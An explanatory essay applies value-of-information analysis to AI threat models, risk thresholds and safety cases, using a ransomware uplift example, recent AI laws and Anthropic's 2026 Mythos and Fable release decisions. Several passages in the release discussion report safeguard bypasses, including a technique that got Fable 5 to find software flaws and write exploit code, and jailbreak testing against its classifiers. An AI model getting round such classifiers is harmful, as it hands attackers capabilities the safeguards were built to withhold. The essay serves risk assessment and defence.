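# Using value of information to make AI threat models useful for decisions

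## What threat models and safety cases are for, and what makes information valuable

A threat model describes how an AI system could lead to harm, including who or what acts, what steps they take, who is harmed and what the damage is. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers and regulators use both to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add, which tests to pay for and where to set legal limits. Value-of-information analysis, a method from the formal study of choice under uncertainty (decision analysis), estimates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something before choosing. An analyst applying it to a threat model looks for the uncertain quantities whose true values could change the decision.

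### The basic terms

Suppose a developer is about to offer a new AI model to the public, and a criminal group wants to use it to break into company networks. A threat model describes each step of the attack. The group collects employees' names and addresses, writes messages that trick an employee into giving up a password, moves from that person's computer to the servers holding valuable files, locks the files and demands a ransom. The threat model also covers the victims, perhaps mid-sized firms with small security teams, and their losses.

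A risk model adds probabilities and amounts to a threat model to estimate expected harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes the work in the same two parts: building a scenario, then estimating likelihood and severity along its path. One set of cyberattack models that the paper reviews has four main inputs: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds and the harm from a success. Uncertain quantities like these are called parameters.

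Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without a given AI system, and uplift is the increase in an attacker's ability, or in the resulting harm, that access to the system causes. If a criminal group would break into ten companies a year with its existing tools and fourteen with the new model, the baseline is ten and the uplift is four. The existing tools may include a rival developer's model, in which case the baseline already includes that model's help. Withholding the new model would prevent only the four additional break-ins. According to Jackson and colleagues, measuring the baseline is getting harder because attackers now use AI in their operations in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. Estimates may have to come from uplift studies, in which researchers recruit people and compare how they perform with and without the model.

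A mitigation is any measure that lowers the probability or size of harm. The developer could train the model to refuse requests for malicious code, monitor accounts for suspicious use, sell access only to verified customers, or not release the model. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluations include benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), uplift studies and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get the model to behave harmfully.

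Evaluations measure risk only indirectly. A high score on a hacking benchmark is evidence of a capability, but how many companies lose money also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how good the companies' defences are. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk and reserve the word "risk" for what results when capabilities combine with attackers and vulnerable targets.

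The developer's safety case might claim that releasing the model with refusals and account monitoring would add acceptably little to cybercrime. That claim would rest on smaller ones, for example that the model refuses most malicious requests and that monitoring catches most of the users who get around the refusals. Jackson and colleagues see safety cases as complementing risk models. The numbers from the risk model serve as evidence, which the safety case organises into an argument for or against deployment. Safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to estimate likelihood and impact.

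### When a fact is worth nothing to a decision

Information has value for a decision only if some possible finding would change the choice. *The Value of Information in War* gives the example of a person wearing a $500 suit on a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain. Rain would ruin the suit, so going without an umbrella carries an expected loss of $50. Suppose an umbrella costs $20 and protects the suit completely. Buying it is the better option unless the chance of rain falls below 4%, the point at which the expected loss equals the price of the umbrella.

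Now suppose a tailor offers, for a fee, to appraise the suit. The owner already knows that it is worth at least $500 and suspects that it may be worth far more. The tailor correctly values it at $2,000, which raises the expected loss from going without the umbrella to an alarming $200. But the appraisal is worth nothing to the decision, because the owner would have bought the umbrella whatever the tailor said. If there had been a real chance that the suit was a $100 imitation, the appraisal would have been worth something, since the owner would not spend $20 to avert an expected loss of $10. The value of an inquiry therefore depends on all the answers it might give, weighed before anyone knows which one it will give.

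A perfectly reliable weather forecast, by contrast, is worth $18 on average. On nine days out of ten it predicts dry weather, and the owner saves $20 by not buying the umbrella. On the tenth it predicts rain, and the owner buys the umbrella as before, so the forecast saves nothing. If the umbrella costs $60, the better choice without a forecast is not to buy it, so the forecast is useful only when it predicts rain.

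The same asymmetry applies to the AI developer. If the developer has decided to sell access only to verified customers, and would do so at any plausible level of uplift, another frightening evaluation result won't change that decision. An evaluation that might show the restriction to be unnecessary could be very useful. A developer that leans towards open release should instead look for the tests most likely to produce bad results, provided those results could be bad enough to change its mind.

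The frightening result may still matter for some other choice, such as whether to warn companies to strengthen their networks. *Science and Decisions* (2009), a US National Research Council report on risk assessment at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), says that the value of information depends on the particular decision, when it is made, and what the decision-maker already knows. In one example, an agency is considering a ban on a nearly obsolete technology, and the report compares a small survey with a large scientific study. The survey would count the businesses that still use the technology. That count affects both the risk the ban would remove and the cost it would impose, so the survey could easily decide the matter. The large study might improve everyone's understanding of the hazard without changing how the options rank. The report warns against using value of information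 to measure scientific merit, and it does not conclude that the study is poor science or a bad use of money in general.

### From business statistics to health and environmental policy

The formal treatment goes back to *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School published in 1961. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that Schlaifer, a classicist who had never taken a statistics course, began teaching the subject when the school's only statistician retired. Schlaifer read the standard works and decided that they were wrong to separate the study of uncertainty from the business decision at hand. Raiffa had come to a similar view while teaching at Columbia, because textbook methods of inference seemed to him largely irrelevant to choosing what to do. He tutored Schlaifer in mathematics before they wrote the book together.

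Raiffa taught the standard problem as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, such as a sample of a certain size, and chance produces a result. The decision-maker then chooses an action, and finally the true state becomes known and determines the payoff. To judge the experiment, one works backwards, finding the best action after each possible result. If the best action is the same after every result, the experiment has no value and it makes sense to skip it.

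The method needs probabilities for the results and for the true state before any data arrive, which in practice means asking people for their judgement. Many statisticians of the time objected to this, but Raiffa and his colleagues collected judgements from engineers and marketing specialists at firms including DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated readily but were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it only about a third of the time. AI risk models that rely on expert estimates have the same problem.

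Ronald Howard of Stanford published "Information Value Theory" in 1966. He had also chosen the name "decision analysis" for the field independently of Raiffa, who learned this only much later. Later writers credit different sources for the method. *The Value of Information in War* names Howard as the inventor, while *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment* (2020), which applies the method to the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to the 1961 book. The reef planners had to decide whether to start restoration with existing techniques or pay for research into them first, a typical value-of-information problem.

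Health economists took up the idea most fully, because a health service has to decide both which treatments to fund and whether to pay for another trial. *Economic evaluation of surgical insertion of ventilation tubes* (2014) credits the economist Karl Claxton with bringing the method into the field some 15 years earlier. In *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005) tried it on six assessments for NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England and Wales on which treatments to use. They estimated what it would be worth to remove all the uncertainty around each decision, which is the upper limit on the value of any real study. The estimates ran from £2.8 million to £865 million, a roughly 300-fold difference that would not be visible in a recommendation that simply called for "further research".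 The lowest was for a technique for preparing cervical screening samples, and the team concluded that the existing recommendation for more research on it should not be a priority. The highest was for drugs that prevent further attacks in stroke patients.

The pilot team finished its core analyses within the planned four weeks, using existing models. It reported that the harder work was structuring the decision, combining the evidence and describing the uncertainty properly. Leaving out a relevant treatment could substantially change the value of research even when it did not change which treatment came out best. The method is now established in the field. Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, introduced good-practice guidance from a task force of the main professional society. However, this does not mean the method determines which research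 gets funded. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, complained that consensus among experts and other interested parties still set most research priorities, with little transparency.

Environmental agencies have used value of information analysis much less. *Value of Information Analysis in Environmental Health Risk Management Decisions* (Yokota and Thompson, 2004) reviewed the published applications, found them "largely demonstrative" and attributed this mainly to the difficulty of the mathematics. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) works through a model of air pollution and stroke. It reports that newer computational methods make the calculation straightforward, but that modellers of health impacts still do not use the analysis routinely.

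Value-of-information calculations are difficult, but the National Research Council pointed to a more basic problem. The analyst has to know what the options are and how the decision-maker would respond to each possible finding, and many public decisions follow no stated rule, so the analyst ends up guessing. Without a list of options, nobody can attempt the calculation, and the assessment tends never to finish because there is always a scientific reason to run one more study. The Council expected that only a small proportion of EPA decisions would justify a full calculation. For the others, it recommended a structured argument in words, explaining how a source of information would change what the decision-maker does and how that change would lead to a better outcome.

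### The dispute over scenario detail

One complaint about AI threat models is that they often describe scenarios at length but give few of the quantities needed to choose between mitigations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes most analysis of catastrophic AI risk as still qualitative. Scenarios have become more sophisticated, but methods for assigning them probabilities or comparing their importance have lagged, so the scenarios are hard to use for ranking mitigations or setting thresholds. When analysts do produce numbers, they often do so separately from the scenarios and quantify whatever they already have data on.

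In the case of the criminal group, suppose the developer can afford only one of two equally priced safeguards, better refusals or better account monitoring. A threat model could include thirty pages on how the group words its messages, which malicious software it prefers and how it launders the ransom. The group behaves this way whichever safeguard the developer picks, so these details help with the choice only if they bear on how many attacks each safeguard would stop. The number of criminal groups may not matter much to the choice either, since doubling it doubles the benefit of both safeguards, but it matters a great deal to whether the developer should pay for any safeguard.

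In *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, Seth Baum, director of the research organisation Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), similarly argues that detailed analysis is generally not worth doing unless a decision depends on it. In his example, nuclear power lowers the risk from climate change but may raise the risk of nuclear war. If energy conservation and renewable sources are clearly better, describing the two risks is enough, without quantifying them. If nuclear power might be the best option, settling the trade-off requires quantifying them. Baum concedes that it is hard to know in advance which analyses will be worth the effort, and that a formal value-of-information study adds more work.

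Detail can still be valuable, because somebody has to write the list of options and uncertainties that a value-of-information calculation starts from. Following the break-in step by step might reveal that nearly every route depends on one stolen password, which would suggest a mitigation that nobody had considered. It might also expose a hazard missing from the original scenario, and a calculation assigns no value to learning about a hazard that its model leaves out. Jackson and colleagues hold that building a risk model is useful even before anyone quantifies it, because the work reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks in the attacker's path.

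Detail also gives critics something to check. A laboratory can test whether a model enables a novice to write software that common antivirus programs miss, but a reviewer can do little with the statement that it "would substantially help criminals". A threat model may also serve more than one decision. The National Research Council observes that some components of a risk assessment, such as an estimate of how harm rises with dose, can inform thousands of later decisions. An account of how criminals break into networks could be reusable in the same way, and an analyst who considers only its effect on this month's release will underestimate its value.

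However, the possibility of reuse can justify including almost any detail, since someone might eventually need it, so assessments can keep growing indefinitely. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also doubted that current data can support much finer models, which may look precise while resting on weak assumptions. The disagreement is partly about facts, namely how often the extra detail in real threat models has revealed a new hazard or given a reviewer a claim to test, and how often it could not have changed the developer's choice of mitigation.

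## Writing down the decision before the scenario

Before describing an attack, an analyst should write down the decision that the description is meant to inform. The record needs to state who decides, what their options are, when they must choose, which losses count, and what decision rule they will use to pick an option from the estimates. Most of this fits on one page, and it determines what the threat model has to contain.

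The date of the decision is easy to leave out. An uplift study that takes twelve weeks can't inform a decision about a release in three weeks unless postponing the release is an option. The analyst should therefore list waiting as an option wherever it is possible, along with the downsides of the delay.

### Four deciders and the same attack

Suppose fifty criminal groups like the one described earlier would use the developer's new model, and that it would raise each group's break-ins from ten a year to fourteen. Each break-in costs the victim $500,000. With these invented figures, releasing the model without safeguards raises the total from 500 break-ins a year to 700, and the extra 200 cause $100 million in losses. Four parties might use this threat model.

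| Who decides | Options | Date | Losses that count | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Release openly, add safeguards, restrict access, withhold | Launch in eight weeks | Added break-ins, cost of safeguards, benefits that users lose | Lowest expected total cost |
| An evaluator with $300,000 | Benchmark, red-teaming, small uplift study | Report due in six weeks | Harm and cost if the developer chooses badly | Largest expected improvement in the developer's choice within the budget |
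| A regulator | No limit, a loose limit, a strict limit | Rule takes effect next year | Added harm from every developer's models, compliance costs, lost benefits | Lowest expected total cost to the public |
| A mid-sized firm | Keep passwords, buy security keys | Annual budget | Its own break-ins, cost of protection | Lowest expected total cost |

The developer needs to know only that the release adds 200 break-ins, but the firm needs to know the totals before and after it. If 10,000 firms are equally exposed, each has a 5% chance of a break-in per year before the release and a 7% chance after it, so its expected loss rises from $25,000 to $35,000. Security keys, small devices that make a stolen password useless on its own, might cost the firm $30,000 a year. If the keys stopped all of these break-ins, they would be worth buying only after the release.

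Before spending any money, the evaluator has to ask the developer which results would change the release plan. If the developer can't name any, the evaluator should spend the money on a different model or question.

A regulator has to set a limit for models that nobody has built yet, so a precise estimate for one model is little use to it. It also needs to know whether inspectors could check a developer's figures. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn that limits on risk give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that regulators may have to make their own estimates to verify compliance.

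### Three decision rules

Suppose the developer has five options. The cost column below includes the expense of running a safeguard and the value that legitimate users lose. All amounts are per year.

| Option | Cost | Added losses that remain | Total | Losses prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | $0 | $100M | $100M | n/a |
| Better refusals | $2M | $80M | $82M | $10.00 |
| Better refusals and account monitoring | $15M | $40M | $55M | $4.00 |
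| Verified customers only | $60M | $10M | $70M | $1.50 |
| No release | $150M | $0 | $150M | $0.67 |

People who agree on every number in the table can still recommend three different releases, depending on their goal. A developer that wants the lowest expected total cost picks monitoring, at $55 million. One that wants the cheapest option that keeps added losses under $20 million has to restrict access to verified customers. One that wants the most risk reduction per dollar stops at better refusals.

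Choosing the option with the lowest total cost requires the most from a threat model, because every loss has to be in the same unit. That is easy enough for ransoms but much harder for deaths or a small chance of a catastrophe. But the best option can stay the same even when an estimate is far off. Monitoring would still be best if the true figure were anywhere between $32.5 million and $150 million, instead of the estimated $100 million.

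Under a risk threshold, the developer needs to know which options meet the limit, and needs the costs only to rank those that do. The choice then depends critically on the share of break-ins that monitoring stops. The table's assumed 60% leaves $40 million in losses, which is over the limit. At 80%, monitoring would just meet the limit, and the developer could avoid the much more expensive restriction on access.

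Neither the number of criminal groups nor the loss per break-in affects the ranking of measures by risk reduction per dollar. The threat model has to supply only the share of harm that each measure prevents, and the developer supplies its cost. This rule suits a fixed budget and a long list of small measures, but it favours cheap measures that leave most of the problem in place. A better version compares the added cost of each further step with the added losses it prevents. Moving from refusals to monitoring costs another $13 million and prevents another $40 million in losses, while moving from monitoring to verified access costs another $45 million and prevents only another $30 million. A developer that stops when an extra dollar prevents less than a dollar of losses would again choose monitoring, the option with the lowest total cost.

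Risk thresholds are common in other dangerous industries. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours and two limits for British nuclear plants. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries pair two limits this way and require operators whose risk falls between them to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, these operators must keep adding safety measures until the cost of adding more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

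Suppose the developer's upper limit were $50 million in added losses. Monitoring would be permissible, but the developer would still have to decide whether spending another $45 million to prevent $30 million in losses is grossly disproportionate. It probably isn't, so this rule could require verified access even though the extra restriction costs more than it saves. Critics of the principle complain that it is vague and encourages harmful risk aversion.

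Somebody still has to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, and that few had weighed costs and benefits systematically. The regulators' limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A limit also has to specify which harms it covers and over what period. Twelve months might fit a company's planning cycle, but it would be too short to cover building a biological weapon, which can take several years.

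Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in risk over that baseline. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier models, or those its competitors are about to release. If every developer includes its rivals' future models, each can treat its own release as harmless on the grounds that the others will release dangerous models anyway.

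### If-then frameworks

AI developers have mostly adopted a different kind of rule, the "if-then" safety framework, in which a developer commits to putting certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compiled the thresholds that companies had published for hacking. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low to medium skill. Magic, a smaller developer, is unusually specific. One of its criteria is a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker must spend to find a new flaw or break critical infrastructure. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a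 fully patched corporate network.

These rules are comparatively quick to apply because nobody has to count criminal groups or estimate what a break-in would cost. For example, a developer could decide to require account monitoring once its model can get from an employee's computer to the file servers without help.

However, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the frameworks set thresholds for capabilities and not for the risk itself. A developer can therefore comply without estimating how much a mitigation lowers the risk. In the worked example, monitoring that stops 60% of the added break-ins and monitoring that stops 80% both satisfy a rule that simply requires monitoring, but only the second meets the $20 million limit. Developers do test whether people can get past their safeguards, but these tests measure how hard that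 is. Estimating how many break-ins the safeguards prevent also requires assumptions about how many attackers would keep trying and what the rest would do instead.

The main argument for capability thresholds is that capabilities are easier to measure than risks. Koessler and colleagues accept this, even though they consider risk thresholds more principled. Risks are hard to estimate because there is little data on past incidents, and because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they want the estimates to inform these choices but not determine them.

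In the worked example, a limit of $20 million allows a model without safeguards to enable at most 0.8 additional break-ins per group each year. Better refusals raise that maximum to 1, monitoring raises it to 2 and verified access raises it to 8. The developer would then look for the test results that correspond to each maximum and write them into its framework as the triggers for each safeguard. Linking a test score to a number of break-ins is the weakest step, but critics can at least see that it is.

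Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has partly moved away from if-then rules. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to determine which set of safeguards each model needed. Under version 3, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic still has to address whether a model has crossed the listed thresholds, but it puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. It publishes this assessment in regular reports.

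### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws on how the largest developers manage severe risks. None of these laws sets a numerical limit on the risk a developer may accept.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Measure 3.3 of the code asks for systemic risk modelling, which is in effect a threat model. Measure 3.4 asks for an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm, though the estimate may be qualitative. Both measures inform the developer's decision on whether to proceed, because the code also asks developers to judge whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. The code also asks for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out in their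 workshop paper that it doesn't define them and that experts don't agree on what they are.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. These disclosures help the state decide whether to penalise a developer for breaking its published commitments, and help outsiders decide how far to trust the developer. The law mostly doesn't define how developers should assess risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than many threat models because it requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The $100 million in the worked example comes from 200 separate break-ins, so it would not qualify even if the total were $2 billion.

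Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it resembles the Californian law and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The frameworks are again useful for overseeing the developer. Incident reports inform a later decision about whether the developer or the state should respond to a failing safeguard, and over time they could supply some of the data that risk models lack. The act lets developers choose how to estimate risk and how much of it to accept.

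A developer could satisfy all three laws by writing a careful threat model without ever comparing its release options. The EU measures come closest to requiring that comparison, because the developer must use an estimate of remaining risk to decide whether to proceed. But the developer can still judge one planned release acceptable without estimating what a different safeguard would achieve.

### The Mythos and Fable releases

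Anthropic made two well-documented release decisions in 2026. The first concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone, released it with hacking requests blocked, given it only to organisations that defend important software, or kept it in-house. On April 7 it chose the third option and gave about 50 organisations access, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their software before attackers obtained similar tools.

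In the system card, a document describing the model and its tests, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. It adds in a footnote that the decision against general release "does not stem from" the requirements of its scaling policy, which is its safety framework. The company explained its reasons in words, but its announcement gives no estimate of the added cybercrime under each option and no level of added cybercrime at which general release would have been acceptable. Outsiders therefore have to work out which unknowns could have changed the choice.

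One question was how much attackers would gain over the tools they already had. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits (working attacks on known flaws), with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, was about three months ahead. If Mythos Preview had only matched GPT-5.5, withholding it would have denied attackers very little.

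The gain in finding new flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also surged. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned. If older models could have found most of the same flaws for the same money, Anthropic could have given defenders much of their head start by paying for those models instead of sharing Mythos Preview. The case for keeping the new model away from attackers would remain, because it rests mostly on exploit development. Epoch AI published its review on June 11, too late for either release decision, although Anthropic had its own test results in April.

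It was also unclear how long a restriction would keep such abilities from attackers. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in models anyone can download had already made the debate irrelevant. We can't infer from a seven-month lead over the trend when attackers will have an equivalent model. But if the restriction had delayed them by only a few weeks, defenders would have had little time to repair anything, and it would have achieved much less.

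Anthropic said it would change its mind about general release if it learned that it could build safeguards that reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less risky model. In the meantime it took the intermediate option of widening access, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations would get it.

On June 9 Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to the trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) send anything that looks like hacking, and most questions on biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".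 Again, the company added more safeguards than its own thresholds required. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers of hacking risk and describes the additional safeguards as a choice prompted by the model's strong test results.

The most important unknown in June was how well the classifiers would resist determined attackers. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. However, the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Finding a complete one before launch might well have justified a delay. The effect on legitimate users was also uncertain. The classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the requests that triggered them were harmless. If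 they had been triggered far more often, continuing with restricted access might have looked better than releasing a model that ordinary programmers found frustrating.

The conclusion also depended on the baseline. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift in hacking relative to Opus 4.8, which follows almost automatically if every hacking request goes to Opus 4.8. For biological weapons, it had measured the uplift from Mythos Preview against the tools available in 2023. A 2023 baseline for hacking would have counted the help that Opus 4.8 gives attackers. That larger number matters to a firm deciding how much to spend on protection, but not to a developer whose older model stays on sale either way.

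Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's tests then showed that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model they covered could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic nevertheless added a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

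Running the same requests through older models takes little effort, and officials could have asked for this test before acting. It is hard to tell whether the result would have changed their decision. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

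## Choosing how much detail the threat model needs

After writing down the options, the analyst can turn the scenario into a risk model by breaking it into quantities that someone can estimate. The break-in example so far uses only three quantities, which are fifty groups, four extra break-ins per group and $500,000 per break-in. An analyst could split the "four extra break-ins" into dozens of smaller quantities, down to the chance that a particular antivirus program misses a particular file. Each split takes expert time and can make the final estimate better or worse.

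### SaferAI's six steps

One of the most developed methods for AI comes from the nonprofit SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues built it around cyberattacks.

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios, which they classify by actor, target and method. The actors range from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states, and the targets are sectors such as finance and health care. This gives 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military networks, and favour attacks that have happened before. They then check that the remaining scenarios cover the main ways AI could help an attacker, by improving skills, increasing the number of attacks or making new kinds of attack possible. They admit that their selection leans towards familiar attacks, but think this may be justified because their models cover only the next 12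 months. That is still a long time in this field, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only four months after their paper came out.

The second step is to split the risk in each scenario into four factors:

Expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In the worked example, suppose each of the fifty groups attacks 100 firms a year and succeeds 10% of the time. At $500,000 per break-in, the baseline is 50 × 100 × 0.10 × $500,000, or $250 million a year. With the new model, each group attacks 112 firms and succeeds 12.5% of the time, for a total of $350 million. The difference is the same $100 million as before, but we can now see where it comes from. Each group makes four more break-ins a year. The higher success rate alone would add 2.5 and the extra attempts alone would add 1.2, while the other 0.3 comes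 from the extra attempts also succeeding more often. In SaferAI's own cyber models, the main source of uplift varied between scenarios.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, mostly from historical frequencies and incident reports. An expert in the field then reviews the estimates. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

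Fourth, the team chooses indicators of what an AI model can do. It uses benchmarks because they are cheap and work on any model, whereas red-teaming and uplift studies are more thorough but quickly go out of date. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the step in question. Some of these tasks must still be too hard for the best models, or the scores will no longer distinguish one model from another.

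The fifth step is to estimate uplift by asking experts to connect those tasks to the attack. The analyst asks them, "If this coding task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with access to that model to develop this malware?" The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating benchmark performance to the parameter. When a new model comes out, the analyst can use its score to read the estimate off the curve without asking the experts again.

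The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They can need up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, so the team has also tried using language models in the role of cybersecurity experts. The language models' estimates followed trends similar to those of one of two human groups. But nobody knows the true values, so agreement between people and AI models can't show that either is accurate.

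The last step is to combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each parameter from the range the experts consider plausible, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. An analyst can use the resulting distribution to find, for example, the chance that annual losses exceed $1 billion. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the team uses a curve with a lower limit a, a peak m and an upper limit b, whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. If the number of attempts is between 40 and 180 and most likely 95, the mean is 100. In each run, the computer draws every parameter from the same expert's estimates, so if an expert is pessimistic about every step, the run reflects that.

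The ranges describe how unsure the experts are about averages, not how much individual attacks vary. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the method probably underestimates total risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such extreme cases separately.

### Combining the steps of an attack

The chance of success is usually the hardest factor to estimate, so it is the one that Murray and colleagues split most finely. They combine the pieces with two main rules. If the attacker has to complete every step, the analyst multiplies the probabilities (the AND rule):

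P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If any one of several routes is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that they all fail and subtracts it from one (the OR rule):

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

Suppose a group can enter a network by stealing a password, which works 25% of the time, or through an unpatched software flaw, which works 20% of the time. Both routes fail with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so the group gets in 40% of the time. It must then reach the file servers and lock the files, each of which works 50% of the time. The whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 10%. If the AI model raises the chance of stealing a password to 37.5% and changes nothing else, the group gets in 50% of the time and the attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time.

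The OR rule assumes that the group can try both routes and that failing at one doesn't affect its chances at the other. If a failed attempt alerts the firm, the group has to commit to one route, which Murray and colleagues represent with a separate CHOICE rule. A group that always chooses passwords would succeed 6.25% of the time without the AI model and about 9.4% of the time with it. The baseline is lower than under the OR rule, but the uplift is larger (3.1 percentage points instead of 2.5) because the group has no second route to fall back on.

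Multiplying average probabilities can also mislead. Suppose half of the firms have good security and half have poor security. Groups inside a network reach the servers 20% of the time at the well-defended firms and 80% of the time at the others, and those that reach the servers lock the files at the same rates. Each step has an average success rate of 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the chance of completing both steps is 34% (the average of 4% and 64%). Murray and colleagues deal with this by estimating each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded. A group that has reached the servers is probably inside a poorly defended firm, so its chance of locking the files is 68%, and 0.50 × 0.68 gives the correct 34%.

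The method doesn't link the number of actors to the success rate, although more criminals will probably attempt attacks if attacks succeed more often. It also assigns no probability to routes that nobody has listed.

### Bayesian networks, risk bands and influence diagrams

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues propose starting from a risk threshold and working out what would determine whether AI crosses it. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity with several possible states and arrows show which quantities influence others. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the states of the nodes feeding into it. The threshold is also a node, with states that might run from "low" to "intolerable". Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their steps, so the two proposals differ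 mainly in scope. Murray and colleagues follow particular attacks from beginning to end, while Jackson and colleagues want to represent the wider balance between attackers and defenders.

Defences also get their own nodes. In the paper's example, the AI's command of language and the company's email filters both affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which an automated AI campaign got 54% of its targets to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same work, a language model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If it did equally well against the AI campaign, fewer than 3% of the emails would arrive and about 1.5% would lead to a click. A threat model that left out the filter would show AI making phishing more than four times as effective, but once the filter is included,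 the result depends mostly on how many companies use one.

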